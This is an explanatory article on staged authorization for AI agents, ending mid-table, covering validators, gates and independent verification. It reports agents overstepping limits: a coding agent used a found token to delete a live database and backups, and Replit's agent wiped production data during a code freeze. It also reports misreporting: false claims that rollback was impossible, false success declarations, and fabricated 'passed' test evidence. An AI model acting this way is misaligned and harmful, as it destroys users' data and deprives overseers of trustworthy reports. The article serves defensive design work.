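# Graduated autonomy for AI agents: enabling later actions only after earlier effects are verified

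## What staged authorization is and why agents need it

Staged authorization divides an AI agent's task into phases, each with its own set of permitted actions. The agent starts with only the first phase's permissions, and a later phase opens once a component outside the agent's control receives evidence that an earlier action had its intended effect. For example, an agent that updates the software on a thousand servers might start with permission to update five of them and get permission for the other 995 only after a monitoring system finds that the five are working.

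The idea draws on computer security and industrial inspection, where versions of it are decades old. Its application to AI agents is new, and most of the writing about it consists of preprints (papers posted before peer review) from 2026, many by one or two people.

### Agents, effects and permissions

An agent is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as programs, accounts or machines. It is usually built around a language model, which can only produce text. To act, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its parameters (such as which record to delete, or which account to pay and how much), and ordinary software runs the function. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports that agents already use tool calls to transfer funds, query databases, run code, send messages and hand work to other agents.

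An effect is the change that a tool call causes outside the agent, such as a record being deleted or money being transferred. Making the call does not guarantee the intended effect. The server may accept the request and never complete it, or it may delete the record from the wrong copy of the database. The agent's report to its user may be the same whether or not the call had its intended effect.

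Permissions determine which of an agent's tool calls the surrounding software will run. Much of the vocabulary for them goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which sets out eight design principles for protecting stored information. Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user has only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. For an agent, this means no route to a protected effect may bypass the check.

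A 2026 incident shows what can happen when an access token permits more than its purpose requires. Jer Crane, the founder of the rental-software company PocketOS, had created a token to add and remove web domains at his hosting provider. The token also gave access to the rest of the provider's API, including the ability to delete storage volumes, as Financial Express reported in *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. A coding agent on a routine task ran into a credential mismatch, found the token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and the backups. Crane said this took nine seconds. He later confirmed that the data had been recovered.

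### A deletion during a code freeze

The simplest arrangement is to grant everything at once: the user states a goal, hands over the credentials and lets the agent work out the details. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, was working in roughly this way in July 2025. He was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a platform where users create applications by describing them in plain language. The trial went wrong, and SaaStr's first-hand account lists the shared database first among the causes. The team had not expected Replit to keep development work and live customer data in one database that the agent could access directly.

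Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes his instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent's file of standing directives contained a similar rule, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. On the ninth day of the project, the agent nonetheless ran a command that pushed changes directly to the live database, and the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies disappeared. When Lemkin asked for a reason, the agent replied that the database had appeared empty and that it had "panicked". The model generated this explanation after the event, so it is poor evidence of what caused the command.

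The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July, in which he wrote that the agent had assured him that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases and that all versions were destroyed. He then reported that the rollback had worked. Replit's documentation, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, had listed database changes among the things a rollback restores. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, instead says Lemkin recovered the data manually. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable, so the evidence that it happened does not depend on Lemkin's word or the agent's.

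A credential limited to a development database would have prevented the deletion without phased authorization, and Replit began separating development databases from production ones within days. *Authorization you build*, a set of undated lecture slides from UT Austin, attributes the deletion to a freeze that existed only in words while the agent's credentials gave it real access. SaaStr doubted that even Replit's new planning-only mode, which lets the agent discuss changes without making them, would enforce a freeze.

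The false claim about recovery bears more directly on staged authorization. For a time, Lemkin's only source on the state of his database was the agent that had damaged it. Its messages were right about the deletion and wrong about the rollback, and their wording gave no sign of which statement was true. The UT Austin slides list the lack of any record besides the agent's own account among the day's failures. Replit's documentation had the right answer, but no part of the system checked the agent's messages against the documentation or the database. If permission for a further step, such as discarding the old database and rebuilding from nothing, had depended on the agent's report, the false report would have allowed that step. Lemkin told Nolan that he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it.

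### Checking each action

A more careful arrangement has a person or a program check every action before it happens. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a preprint on a platform for scientific computing, describes a working system in which a person does the checking. The agent may freely read logs and documentation and edit files inside the user's own project directories. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, and always before submitting a workflow.

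Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users switch off the prompts entirely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announces that the product will ask less often, reports that users approve 97% of prompts. This figure is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks because, as Anthropic concedes, most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. But when users almost never refuse, their approval gives little assurance that they would catch the rare action they should refuse.

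A program can check an agent's actions without getting tired. Uchibeke, whose company builds authorization software, proposes one that intercepts each tool call and compares it with a written policy, such as a maximum payment per transaction. The median check took 53 milliseconds. In a public contest with a $5,000 bounty, attackers manipulated the model successfully 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, while a similar group under a restrictive policy failed in all 879 attempts. These are the developer's own results, and the two groups were not identical, but the results are reasonable evidence that a rule in code can block an action even when an attacker has persuaded the model to attempt it.

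Uchibeke states that the design does not protect against authorized actions that have unintended side effects. Its decision depends on the requested call and its context, the agent's credential and the policy. The result of an earlier call can affect the decision only if someone has arranged for the context to include it. Otherwise, a request to update every server would get the same answer whether an earlier trial had failed or succeeded.

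### Authority that opens in phases

Windley (2026), in *It's Not Just What Agents Can Do...It's When They Can Do It!*, argues that the order of an agent's actions is an authorization problem as well as a matter of organizing the work. Conventional systems decide whether a given user may read a given file, but a system authorizing an agent must decide whether the agent may take an action now, given what has happened so far.

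In one of Windley's cases, an agent summarizes a set of documents and then emails the summary to a group. The agent needs the mail account only for the last step. If it has access from the start, sensitive material from the inbox could leak into the work. Windley would withhold the account until the agent has finished the summary and somebody has reviewed it. Whether the same permission is safe depends only on when the agent receives it.

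Another case is the canary release, in which engineers test a new version of a service on a small part of the system before installing it everywhere. Windley's deployment agent starts with a token (a digital pass) that is valid only for the canary environment. If the new version passes its health checks there, the monitoring system issues a second token for the full rollout. A policy then checks that the service and version on that token match those in the agent's request, so the agent cannot use one version's token to release another. An agent with both permissions from the start could install a faulty version on every server before anyone checked the canary.

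The canary case contains the main parts of staged authorization. The monitoring system is the validator, a component outside the agent's control that checks whether the earlier effect occurred as intended. The policy check is the gate, which blocks the full rollout until the validator has accepted the evidence. In the email case, the condition is a reviewer's approval of the text, which is a sensible precaution but does not establish that anything in the world has changed. Windley's wider list includes both kinds of condition, such as a manager's consent to a payment and a confirmed backup before deleting records.

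Windley offers an argument and short samples of policy code, but no experiment. *FAVA* (2026), a preprint, provides some evidence that developers want such rules. It studied public software projects containing instruction files for coding agents. Permissions in those files were rarely fixed and instead depended on the state of the running system and the order of steps. Over 40% of the projects used nested or conditional rules, such as allowing internet access only for queries to an official interface. However, these files only instruct a model, which can disregard them. Replit's agent violated a directive in the same kind of file.

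Changing permissions during a task also creates a new target for attack. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that protection becomes much more complex once running programs can request changes in access. In their example, finding out whether a user named O'Hara can reach a file also requires checking whether O'Hara can change the rules about who may reach it, and then who can change the rules about changing those rules. Agents raise the same problem, since a gate gives no protection if the agent can edit it. *PegasusAI Studio* gives this as the reason for guarding files outside the project, because an unprompted write to the agent's own configuration could alter its permissions.

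### Two senses of graduated autonomy

People also use "graduated autonomy" for a slower process. After the deletion, SaaStr recommended that agents begin with minimal permissions and earn broader ones by showing they are reliable, which it called "gradual trust escalation". *PegasusAI Studio* has a three-level scale of this kind. At the lowest level the agent only answers questions and proposes changes, and at the highest it acts without confirmation. The developers have not yet moved any class of action to that level.

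Staged authorization works within one task. The agent can start the next phase only when a condition in the current task is met, such as this version running healthily on these servers, and the permission can lapse when the task ends. Authority earned over many tasks depends on the agent's track record. Neither can replace the other, because an agent with hundreds of clean rollouts can still ship a broken version, and one healthy canary deployment is weak evidence about the agent's next hundred tasks.

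### Older practices

The closest precedent in computing is separation of privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. Their examples include bank safe-deposit boxes and the two-person command for firing a nuclear weapon, and they credit Roger Needham with pointing out the principle's relevance to computers in 1973. In staged authorization, the agent's request is one key and the validator's finding is the other. The second key adds no protection if the validator merely repeats what the agent reports.

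Staged authorization borrows from canary releases, which expose a small part of a system to a change first. It also borrows from industrial work the hold point, a stage in an inspection plan where a crew must stop until a designated inspector approves the work. Building sites often have a hold point before the concrete pour, because the inspector can still see the steel reinforcement that the concrete will cover.

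## How one verified effect enables the next phase

Suppose a company wants an agent to move a million customer records from an old database to a new one and then delete the originals. The deletion needs the most care, because a copying mistake may be discovered only after the originals are gone. Windley's *It's Not Just What Agents Can Do...It's When They Can Do It!* includes a short version of this case.

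With staged authorization, the task might have three phases. In the copying phase, the agent can read the old database, write to the new one and make a backup, but it cannot delete anything. A validator then compares the number of records in the two databases and their checksums (short values computed from data, which almost always differ when the data differ). It also restores the backup on a spare machine to check that it works. If every check passes, the agent moves to the sample phase and may delete 10,000 records, or 1% of the total, from the old database. The validator then checks that those records are gone, that the other 990,000 remain, and that the company's software can find the 10,000 customers in the new database. If these checks pass too, the agent may delete the remaining records in the final phase.

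The sample deletion can reveal faults that a comparison of the two databases would miss. For example, deleting a customer might also delete that customer's invoices in a linked table, or a forgotten program might still read from the old database. If the validator was wrong about the copy, the agent can delete at most 10,000 records before the next check. The user also sets a ceiling in advance, here deletion from this one table, and the agent never goes beyond it, however many checks pass.

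### From proposal to verified effect

Every action in the migration goes through the same cycle. Creadore (2026), in *From Proposal to Verified Effect*, sets it out in detail for Praxa, a system that sits between a language model and the tools it uses. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher. Praxa records the status of each action as follows:

```
proposed → denied
proposed → admitted → dispatched → verified, failed or uncertain
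```

The agent starts by proposing a specific action, such as deleting records 1 to 10,000 from the old customer table. It cannot delete them itself because it does not have the database password. A separate program, the broker, holds the password and carries out the deletion.

A policy check then admits or denies the proposal. Praxa's check has seven conditions. The system must have authenticated the requester, and the request must belong to the right customer account and fall within the scope the user delegated. The request must have any consent or approval it needs, and enough budget must remain. The permission must be recent and unrevoked, and the policy must allow this kind of action on this target. If any condition fails, Praxa denies the action, and nothing in the model's prompt can override the denial.

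Once Praxa admits the action, the broker dispatches it. The database may reply that it has accepted the command, but this does not make the effect verified. Praxa requires evidence from a separate read, one that does more than repeat the agent's message or the database's reply. If the read shows that the 10,000 records have gone, the effect is verified. If it shows that they are still there, the action has failed. If the connection drops after the broker sends the command, the outcome is uncertain, and it stays uncertain until a verifier has compared the intended deletion with the actual state of the database. (Settling such cases is a problem in itself, since repeating an action may carry it out twice.)

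Praxa's sequence describes one action and does not divide a task into phases. To build phases from it, the operator requires one action to have the status "verified" before a later one can be admitted. For example, if a deletion depends on a backup, the deletion stays blocked if the backup failed or its status is unknown.

Creadore lists five invariants, rules that must hold whatever the agent does:

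- No proposal authorizes itself. The agent's request to delete records cannot also serve as the permission to delete them.
- No layer of permissions restores what another layer has denied. Praxa works out the agent's usable tools by taking only those that appear on every relevant list, such as the user's and the workflow's, and then removing any that someone has explicitly forbidden.
- No acknowledgment certifies its own effect. A reply of "OK" from the database does not prove that it deleted anything.
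- Unresolved uncertainty remains visible. Nobody may record a timeout as a success to keep the task moving.
- No synthetic test score puts a new version of the system into service. This rule covers updates to Praxa itself, which also need a review, and has little bearing on a task like the migration.

The evidence that Praxa follows these rules comes from its developer. Creadore reports that all 1,027 unit tests and 89 further tests in the target software environment passed, but the detailed test records are not public and nobody has reproduced the results independently. There is no formal proof, and no trial in which an attacker tries to break the rules. Creadore has written a protocol for such a trial, with 420 groups of attack and fault scenarios, but has not run it.

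A small pilot compared a basic agent with one that also planned, checked its own work and rolled back mistakes, giving each three attempts at 12 real computer tasks. Each passed 17 of 36 attempts, but the more elaborate agent used 37% more input tokens and 51% more output tokens (the units of text that a model processes). This is weak evidence against validators outside the agent's control, because the same model did the work and the checking. Creadore suggests that this may partly explain the tie, since a model reviewing its own work can repeat its errors.

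### Two ways to write the rule

The rule that a verified effect opens the next phase can take the form of a standing policy. Windley gives this pseudocode for the migration:

```
permit delete_source_records
when backup_status == "verified";
```

The policy exists before the task starts and can cover every migration the company runs. The agent makes the same request before and after the backup check, and the result changes because `backup_status` has changed. The policy therefore works only if the agent cannot change that field. A real version would also need to specify which backup must be verified, because last month's verified backup would satisfy the condition as written.

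The other option is to issue a new permission after each phase, as the monitoring system does in Windley's canary release. Adapted to the migration, the policy for that case might look like this:

```
permit delete_remaining_records
when delegation.type == "sample_deletion_passed"
  && delegation.table == request.table
  && delegation.backup == request.backup;
```

Here the validator issues the token, which names the table and the backup it has checked.

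Windley recommends standing policies for recurring work and institutional rules, since operators can inspect and change them without modifying the agent. Issued permissions suit one-off tasks, where writing a lasting policy for every case would be impractical. Windley expects most real systems to combine the two. A company could have a standing rule that no agent deletes records without a verified backup and, for each migration, issue a token that specifies the table, the backup and the records.

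The two forms behave differently when circumstances change. A standing policy looks up the current status at every request, so if someone finds that the backup is corrupt and updates the field, the next deletion fails. A token stays valid until it expires or someone revokes it, unless the gate also checks the current state. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a preprint on high-risk AI actions, lists several ways a permission can be out of date by the time the agent uses it. The evidence may have expired, the system's state or the policy may have changed, the approval may cover an earlier version of the object, or the action itself may have changed after the check. In the migration, customers might keep signing up through the old database after the validator has compared it with the new one. The agent would then delete records that never reached the new database, relying on a comparison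 that was correct when the validator made it.

Rechecking at the moment of the action reduces this risk. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an $8,000 order that a policy permits once the order has compliance clearance. If the basis for that decision changes, the gate must reject the old permission when the order is about to take effect, even if the agent's general authority to place orders hasn't changed. For the migration, the simplest precaution is to block all writes to the old database from before the comparison until the deletion is complete.

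### Tasks as graphs of dependent effects

A single chain of phases is too simple for many tasks. The sample deletion needs both a matching copy and a working backup, and neither of these depends on the other:

```
copy matches source ──┐
                      ├──> delete 1% ──> delete the rest
backup restores ──────┘
```

*ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Huawei, uses graphs of this kind to control agents that operate devices. Each thing a device can do has a contract that states the conditions for using it, its intended effects, the evidence needed to establish those effects, and the rules for recovering from an interruption. The agent uses the contracts to plan, and the system uses them to decide which actions to allow. An arrow in the plan shows only that one action is supposed to prepare for another. The later action becomes available when evidence establishes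 that the earlier one had its intended effect.

The main example is a household robot that picks up an object, opens a cabinet, puts the object inside and closes the cabinet. After each action, the system assigns one of four verdicts to the evidence. "Satisfied", the only verdict that counts as progress, means the evidence meets the requirement. "Unsatisfied" means the evidence consistently fails the requirement, and "insufficient evidence" means the system has too few usable observations. "Unknown" covers cases such as conflicting readings.

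Whether the agent may repeat an action also depends on the reason for repeating it. If the robot tried to open the cabinet and a reliable reading shows that it is still closed, opening it again is a retry, which the contract may allow. If someone has closed the cabinet since the robot opened it, opening it again is a repair, because the original action succeeded. If the robot has put the object inside but no evidence has arrived, the system blocks another attempt, and the agent can only look again or stop. A repair does not count towards the retry limit, but every repetition counts towards a fixed limit on physical actions. The agent cannot get extra attempts by revising its plan or by calling a retry a repair.

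Li and colleagues deal with outdated evidence by keeping the history of verified effects separate from the effects that still count. When someone closes the cabinet, the record that it was opened remains, but the robot may no longer put anything inside. If the migration followed the same rule, erasing the verified backup would block the deletion again.

Li and colleagues prove that whenever the system marks a task complete, the task's requirements are met. They assume that the contracts describe the devices correctly, that any evidence the system accepts is true, and that the system discards outdated progress instead of relying on it. They also assume that every relevant action goes through the system and that the listed requirements add up to the user's goal. The proof covers the abstract rules, and they do not claim that it covers every path through their program.

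Li and colleagues ran their main experiment on a simulated device, using 17 scenarios with scripted requests in place of a language model. In 14 scenarios, the task could be completed within the rules. The other three tested whether the system would stop. The scenarios included faults such as missing or stale evidence and evidence about the wrong object. They compared ADF-EA with direct calls to the device and with their own versions of two published methods, ToolGate and Verified Tool Calls.

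| Outcome | ADF-EA | ToolGate | Verified Tool Calls | Direct calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed with valid evidence (of 14) | 14 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Stopped unnecessarily (of 14) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Declared complete with the goal unmet (of 17) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Actions that broke the rules | 0 | 10 | 14 | 14 |

ADF-EA's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Li and colleagues designed both the scenarios and the rules, and some scenarios tested features that only ADF-EA has, such as enforcing a budget across a whole task. The experiment shows that the system follows its rules under the faults its designers thought of.

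Tests with language models support the same conclusion. In a simulated task, an agent had to turn off a light, close a door and lock it. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the agent with direct access falsely declared success in 6 of 18 runs, while the agent working through ADF-EA never did. Both completed all nine runs in which success was possible. The ADF-EA agent needed 118 model calls, compared with the direct-access agent's 89, because it often repeated requests that the system had refused.

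In two further tests, the gate blocked progress even though nothing was wrong with the effect. In three simulated household runs, the object was safely inside its container, but the experimenters withheld the evidence. The system correctly blocked all four attempts to repeat the action, but it also prevented the agent from closing the container, and all three runs ended with the task unfinished. In the other test, ADF-EA handled five of six new combinations of actions. It could not start the sixth because its graph required an action to produce a condition that was already true, while the three simpler methods completed all six. All the tests were simulated, and the main experiments handled steps in sequence, so they provide little evidence about graphs with several branches running at once.

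### How often an open gate is wrong

A validator can make two kinds of error. A false pass opens the gate although the effect did not occur as intended, and a false hold keeps it shut although the effect did occur. Let *p* be the chance that the effect failed, *b* the chance that the validator passes a failed effect, and *a* the chance that it holds back a successful one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an open phase rests on a failed effect is:

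*pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*))

As an illustration, suppose that companies run 10,000 migrations like the one above and that the copying phase fails in 5% of them. Suppose also that the validator passes 10% of the failures and holds back 5% of the successes. It then passes 50 of the 500 failed migrations and 9,025 of the 9,500 successful ones. The sample phase therefore starts 9,075 times, and in 50 of those cases, or about 0.55%, it depends on a failed copy or backup. Without the gate, the figure would be 5%.

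If the validator passes 95% of failures, which can happen when it relies on the same faulty evidence as the agent, it lets through 475 failed migrations along with the 9,025 successful ones. Failures then make up 5% of the 9,500 migrations that pass, the same error rate the agent would have had without the gate. The gate therefore doesn't reduce the error rate, and it holds back 475 successful migrations.

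A gate adds no information when *b* equals 1 − *a*, because the validator is then as likely to pass a failed effect as a successful one. A low rate of false holds doesn't by itself show that a gate is useful, since a validator that approves everything has no false holds.

The agent's reliability matters too. If 20% of migrations fail and the validator is as good as in the first case, about 2.6% of opened phases follow a failed migration. An operator who measures a gate with a careful agent and then switches to a careless one should expect more wrongly opened phases, even if the validator works as before.

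The chance of a false hold grows with the number of gates in a task. If each of five gates wrongly stops 5% of successful steps, and their errors are independent, about 23% of faultless runs will stop at least once (1 − 0.95^5). Each stop takes someone's time, and frequent stops could lead people to approve everything, as users of coding agents tend to do.

Operators might respond by having the validator check again after a hold. If the second check is independent of the first, the rate of false holds drops from 5% to 0.25%, and nearly 99% of faultless runs pass all five gates. But failed effects also get a second chance to pass, so the rate of false passes rises from 10% to 19%, and the share of open phases that rest on a failed effect rises from 0.55% to about 1%. The second check may be worth the added risk before a deletion of 10,000 records but not before the deletion of the other 990,000.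 When an effect is slow to appear, waiting before the first check avoids some false holds without giving failed effects a second chance to pass.

### A proof that rules out false success

*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026), a single-author preprint about agents that work unattended for long periods, sets out conditions under which false passes would disappear. At the start of a run, a language model turns the user's goal into a plan, and each step has a check that a computer can run. A scheduler then takes the agent through the plan one step at a time. The run can end as "done" only if the checks have run and passed; otherwise, it stalls.

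Deng's no-false-success theorem states that if a run ends as "done", the user's goal has been achieved. It rests on three assumptions:

- Gate soundness: if a check passes, the condition it tests for is true.
- Floor enforcement: the run cannot reach "done" unless the required checks have actually run and passed.
- Plan coverage: if all the conditions in the plan are true, the goal has been achieved.

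The proof considers a run that has ended as "done". Floor enforcement means that the run passed every check on the way there, gate soundness means that the condition behind each check is true, and plan coverage means that these conditions together amount to the goal. The theorem concerns a final claim of success, but the same reasoning applies to opening a phase if "the next phase is open" replaces "done". In practice, the theorem provides a list of the places where a false pass can come from.

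If gate soundness fails, a check passes when it should not. In the migration, a faulty script might compare the old database with itself and report a perfect match. Deng verified this assumption with unit tests of the program that takes the agent through its plan. Such tests can show that the program runs each check and acts correctly on the result, but not that a check a model wrote for a particular task is a good one. Deng describes the checks' false-positive rate as measurable but does not report it separately.

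If floor enforcement fails, an agent that can edit the file recording its run's status could write "done" there and bypass the checks, however good they are. Deng again relied on unit tests of the code, which are more convincing here because the assumption is about the code.

If plan coverage fails, every check can give a correct result while the goal remains unmet. For example, the validator might confirm that a million records reached the new database when the plan left out the customers' uploaded documents. This kind of failure occurred in an early test with a weak model, where three of seven runs ended in false success. In one, the user had asked for a file called `hello.py`, but the plan checked for `hellopy.py`. In another, the user wanted a program that evaluates arithmetic safely and rejects malicious input, but the agent passed the checks with a function that adds two integers, because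 that was all the plan required.

Deng's remedy was an auditor that compares the plan with the user's request before work starts. A short script looks for missing file names, tests and safety requirements, and a language model then looks for subtler omissions. Both compare only the wording, so neither would detect that the user forgot to mention the uploaded documents.

The remaining type of error, a check that fails although its condition is true, can only stall the run. Deng considers stalling preferable to false success for unattended agents, because a person can pick up a stalled run later, while a false success may already have done damage.

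The main experiment covered 70 programming tasks. Twenty were short problems with hidden traps, and 50 came from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in open-source software. Deng ran each task five times with each of three models, for a total of 1,050 runs. Goal-Autopilot falsely reported success in 10 of them (0.95%). On the same tasks, Reflexion, a method in which the agent reviews its own attempts, falsely reported success in 85 runs (8.1%). StateFlow, which also takes the agent through a set of states but does not require a passed check at the end, did so in 263 runs (25%).

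These percentages make the gate look better than it was, because Goal-Autopilot rarely claimed success. The auditor stopped 866 runs before the agent had done any work. Goal-Autopilot claimed success 90 times, and 10 of those claims (11%) were false, compared with 48% of Reflexion's claims and 47% of StateFlow's. This comparison is more useful for staged authorization, because a phase opens only when the system reports success. Goal-Autopilot was much more reliable by this measure, but it completed only 80 tasks, all of them short problems, while StateFlow completed 293. (One table in the paper gives 85 for Goal-Autopilot, which does not fit the row's total.) On SWE-bench Lite, all five of Goal-Autopilot's claims of success were false.

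Deng argues that the comparison with StateFlow isolates the benefit of requiring a passed check. However, the auditor ran only in Goal-Autopilot and stopped 82% of its runs, so much of the difference between the two systems may come from refusing to start. The agent would probably have failed in many of those runs anyway, but in a pilot of 35 runs, the auditor blocked seven that would have produced correct work.

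Deng attributes all 10 false successes to gaps in the plans, but faulty checks are hard to rule out without separate figures for them. The true number of false successes may also be slightly higher. An appendix mentions three more runs that the system marked as done but that failed an independent test, and Deng counted these as stalls.

All 10 came from the strongest of the three models. Deng attributes this to the weaker models being unable to write code plausible enough to pass the checks. If Deng is right, a more capable agent may produce more failures that a given set of checks cannot catch, so operators should measure the false-pass rate again after upgrading the agent.

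The theorem's proof also assumes that every condition met before "done" is still true at the end, although the scheduler may have checked some of them hours earlier. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that an effect still hold when a later action depends on it. In the migration, the validator would have to confirm before the final deletion that the backup it restored at the start still exists.

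## Separating the agent that proposes from the component that validates

The checks in the migration protect the customer records only if the agent cannot influence the validator that runs them. If the agent compares the two databases itself, a misunderstanding that made it copy the wrong table can also make it check the wrong table.

The broker, which carries out the agent's actions, should start the validator whenever an action finishes. An agent that decides when the validator runs can skip it or rerun it until the action passes.

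The operator should write the comparison and its pass mark before the task begins, and store them where the agent cannot edit them. Lowering the required match from 100% to 99% would be a small edit to a script, but in a database of a million customers, the check would still pass with 10,000 records missing.

The validator needs its own account with read-only access to both databases. If the agent can get that account's credentials, it can file a finding in the validator's name.

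The validator should see the databases and the user's original request, and not depend on the agent's explanation of them. A note such as "the 300 missing rows are duplicates" can carry the agent's mistake into the check. Showing the validator too little is also a risk. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a language model was judging an answer that drew on three source passages, and flagged it only when it could also see the passages.

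Finally, the agent must have no way to stop the validator. The operator needs a way to stop a validator that has gone wrong, but any interrupted check must leave the agent's later actions blocked.

### Three kinds of independence

Engineers who check critical software have long had rules for separating checkers from developers. IEEE Std 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts these three kinds of independence to coding agents that write programs and then test their own work.

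Technical independence means that the validator does not share the agent's conversation, reasoning or files. It may also use a different model. Managerial independence means that the software loop running the agent does not start, configure or terminate the validator. Incentive independence replaces financial independence and means that the validator's objective is not tied to the agent's success. A validator rewarded for avoiding release delays has the same reason as the agent to pass bad work.

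A validator can easily have one kind of independence without the others. If an agent uses another company's model as the validator and writes the validator's instructions, the validator has some technical independence but no managerial independence. The definitions do not mention credentials, but a validator running under the agent's account is hard to call independent in any of these senses.

Sion and April also set out five principles:

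- No self-certification. Nothing the agent produces counts as evidence on its own, and this includes the tests it writes.
- Information asymmetry. The agent does not see the validator's checks. When one fails, the agent gets only a reproducible counterexample, such as a customer whose record is missing from the new database. An agent that could read the checks might work towards passing them and neglect whatever they leave out.
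- Specification before code. The validator derives its checks from the written requirements and freezes them before it looks at the agent's work. In the migration, it would decide that uploaded documents must be copied before seeing whether the agent had copied any.
- Verify, do not repair. A validator that fills in the missing records itself would next have to judge its own work.
- Explicit residual uncertainty. The validator reports what it did not check, and a human decides whether to release the software.

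The last principle doesn't fit staged authorization well, because a gate often opens without a human present. In those cases, the operator has to decide in advance which unchecked items should keep the gate closed.

### Deciding who may certify each fact

A division of roles can go down to individual facts. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PyRUA-DataFarm*, describe a system that produces training data for robots. A coding agent receives a short recording of a robot in a real scene, rebuilds the scene in a simulator and writes a controller that performs a task there. A video model then makes the simulated footage look real. For each kind of fact in the resulting data, Zhang and colleagues specify which components may propose it and which may certify it:

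| Fact | May propose it | Certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Coding agent | Original recording |
| Appearance | Coding agent, video model | Original recording and real reference images |
| Objects | Coding agent, original recording | Simulator |
| Robot's actions | Coding agent | Simulator |
| State of the scene | Coding agent | Simulator |
| Admission to the dataset | Nobody | Verifiers and reviewers |

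The coding agent can propose almost everything but cannot certify any of it. The verifiers and reviewers can only admit or reject an episode, not alter it or relax the definition of success.

The system also hides the test from the agent that has to pass it. One role writes a judge, a program that decides whether the robot has succeeded, and freezes it before another role starts writing the controller. The second role learns whether each practice run passed but cannot read the judge, and the final test uses starting positions that role has not seen.

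The separation is weaker in practice than in the table. Reviewers have the same file permissions as the author whose work they review, so the system can detect an edit to a reviewed file but cannot prevent it. The agent also writes the settings for the program that checks the finished videos. As a safeguard, the system tries those settings on deliberately damaged episodes, with objects deleted or events shifted in time, and the right check has to catch each kind of damage. The simulator is supposed to be trusted only after it passes tests of the skills a task needs, but the implementation includes such tests only for cloth, and only one of the five tasks involves cloth.

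Separation also does not help when nobody checks a requirement. In one run, the reviewers admitted five episodes of a robot beating a drum. Zhang and colleagues later found that four of these episodes exceeded the speed limit of the robot's joints, which the reviewers had not tested. In a run with a different agent, a reviewer rejected the first five drum episodes for the same fault.

### Records of tests that never ran

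Gorinevski (2026) describes Nidus, a system that supervises software development by AI agents and checks each change against a set of rules before saving it. During its development, agents could file evidence themselves, and one submitted evidence with the status "passed" for features it had never tested, naming the source as "governance-audit". Gorinevski counts 78 incidents of fabricated evidence.

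The repair has three parts. Nidus now accepts evidence only from registered sources, such as its own test program or a human review. This would be a weak defence by itself, since an agent could copy a registered name as easily as it made one up. The server also computes a hash (a kind of checksum) of the test files, and the agent never handles it. A single operation runs the tests, computes the hash and files the record, so an agent cannot file a record without running the tests.

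The repair establishes that a test ran, but not that the test was adequate. In one of Gorinevski's examples, the agent chooses which test file to attach to a feature, so it could attach an empty test and still get a genuine record of running it. Gorinevski also assumes that the supervising program is intact, that the software running the tests reports results accurately, and that the people who write the rules are trustworthy.

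Nidus also uses this kind of evidence to enforce the order of steps. An agent working on chip designs kept skipping the checks that should come before synthesis, the step that turns a design into a circuit, and each failed synthesis run cost $100 to $150. The rules now block a later step until the required source has provided evidence for the earlier ones.

All of this works only if the agents cannot remove the rules. When Gorinevski deleted ten rules from a test copy of the system, Nidus allowed every deletion because the copy lacked the marker that makes a rule permanent. In a separate test with the marker in place, Nidus blocked deletion. The evidence for Nidus comes from one author's account of his own company's deployment. He has applied for a patent on part of the design, and no one has yet independently replicated the results.

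### Fixed code, a second model or a person

The validator can be ordinary code, another language model or a human. Fixed code suits checks that an operator can state exactly, such as whether two record counts match or a file exists. It gives the same answer every time, and an agent cannot persuade it to change that answer. But *VReAct* (2026), which describes a design for agents with built-in verification, acknowledges that such a check passes any work whose errors it does not test for. The check can also share the agent's errors if the agent wrote it, or if its author misread the requirements in the same way.

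Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, found that Terminal-Bench, a set of automatically scored computer tasks, gave full marks to a faulty routine. An agent had written the routine to quickly find a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and its eigenvector, but it returned wrong answers for some matrices that mixed very large and very small numbers. The correctness tests used only one random matrix of each size, and the speed test used many more but discarded the answers.

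A second language model can check things that are hard to reduce to a rule, such as whether an email answers the customer's question. Its independence is harder to establish. Sion and April ran the most direct experiment on this, using three small web-style services. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each service and its tests. A validator then wrote its own tests in a fresh session, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. Sion and April measured how many of 46 deliberately inserted faults each set of tests caught, averaged over five runs:

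| Who wrote the tests | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| The agent | 85.1% |
| The same model in a fresh session | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 in a fresh session | 85.1% |

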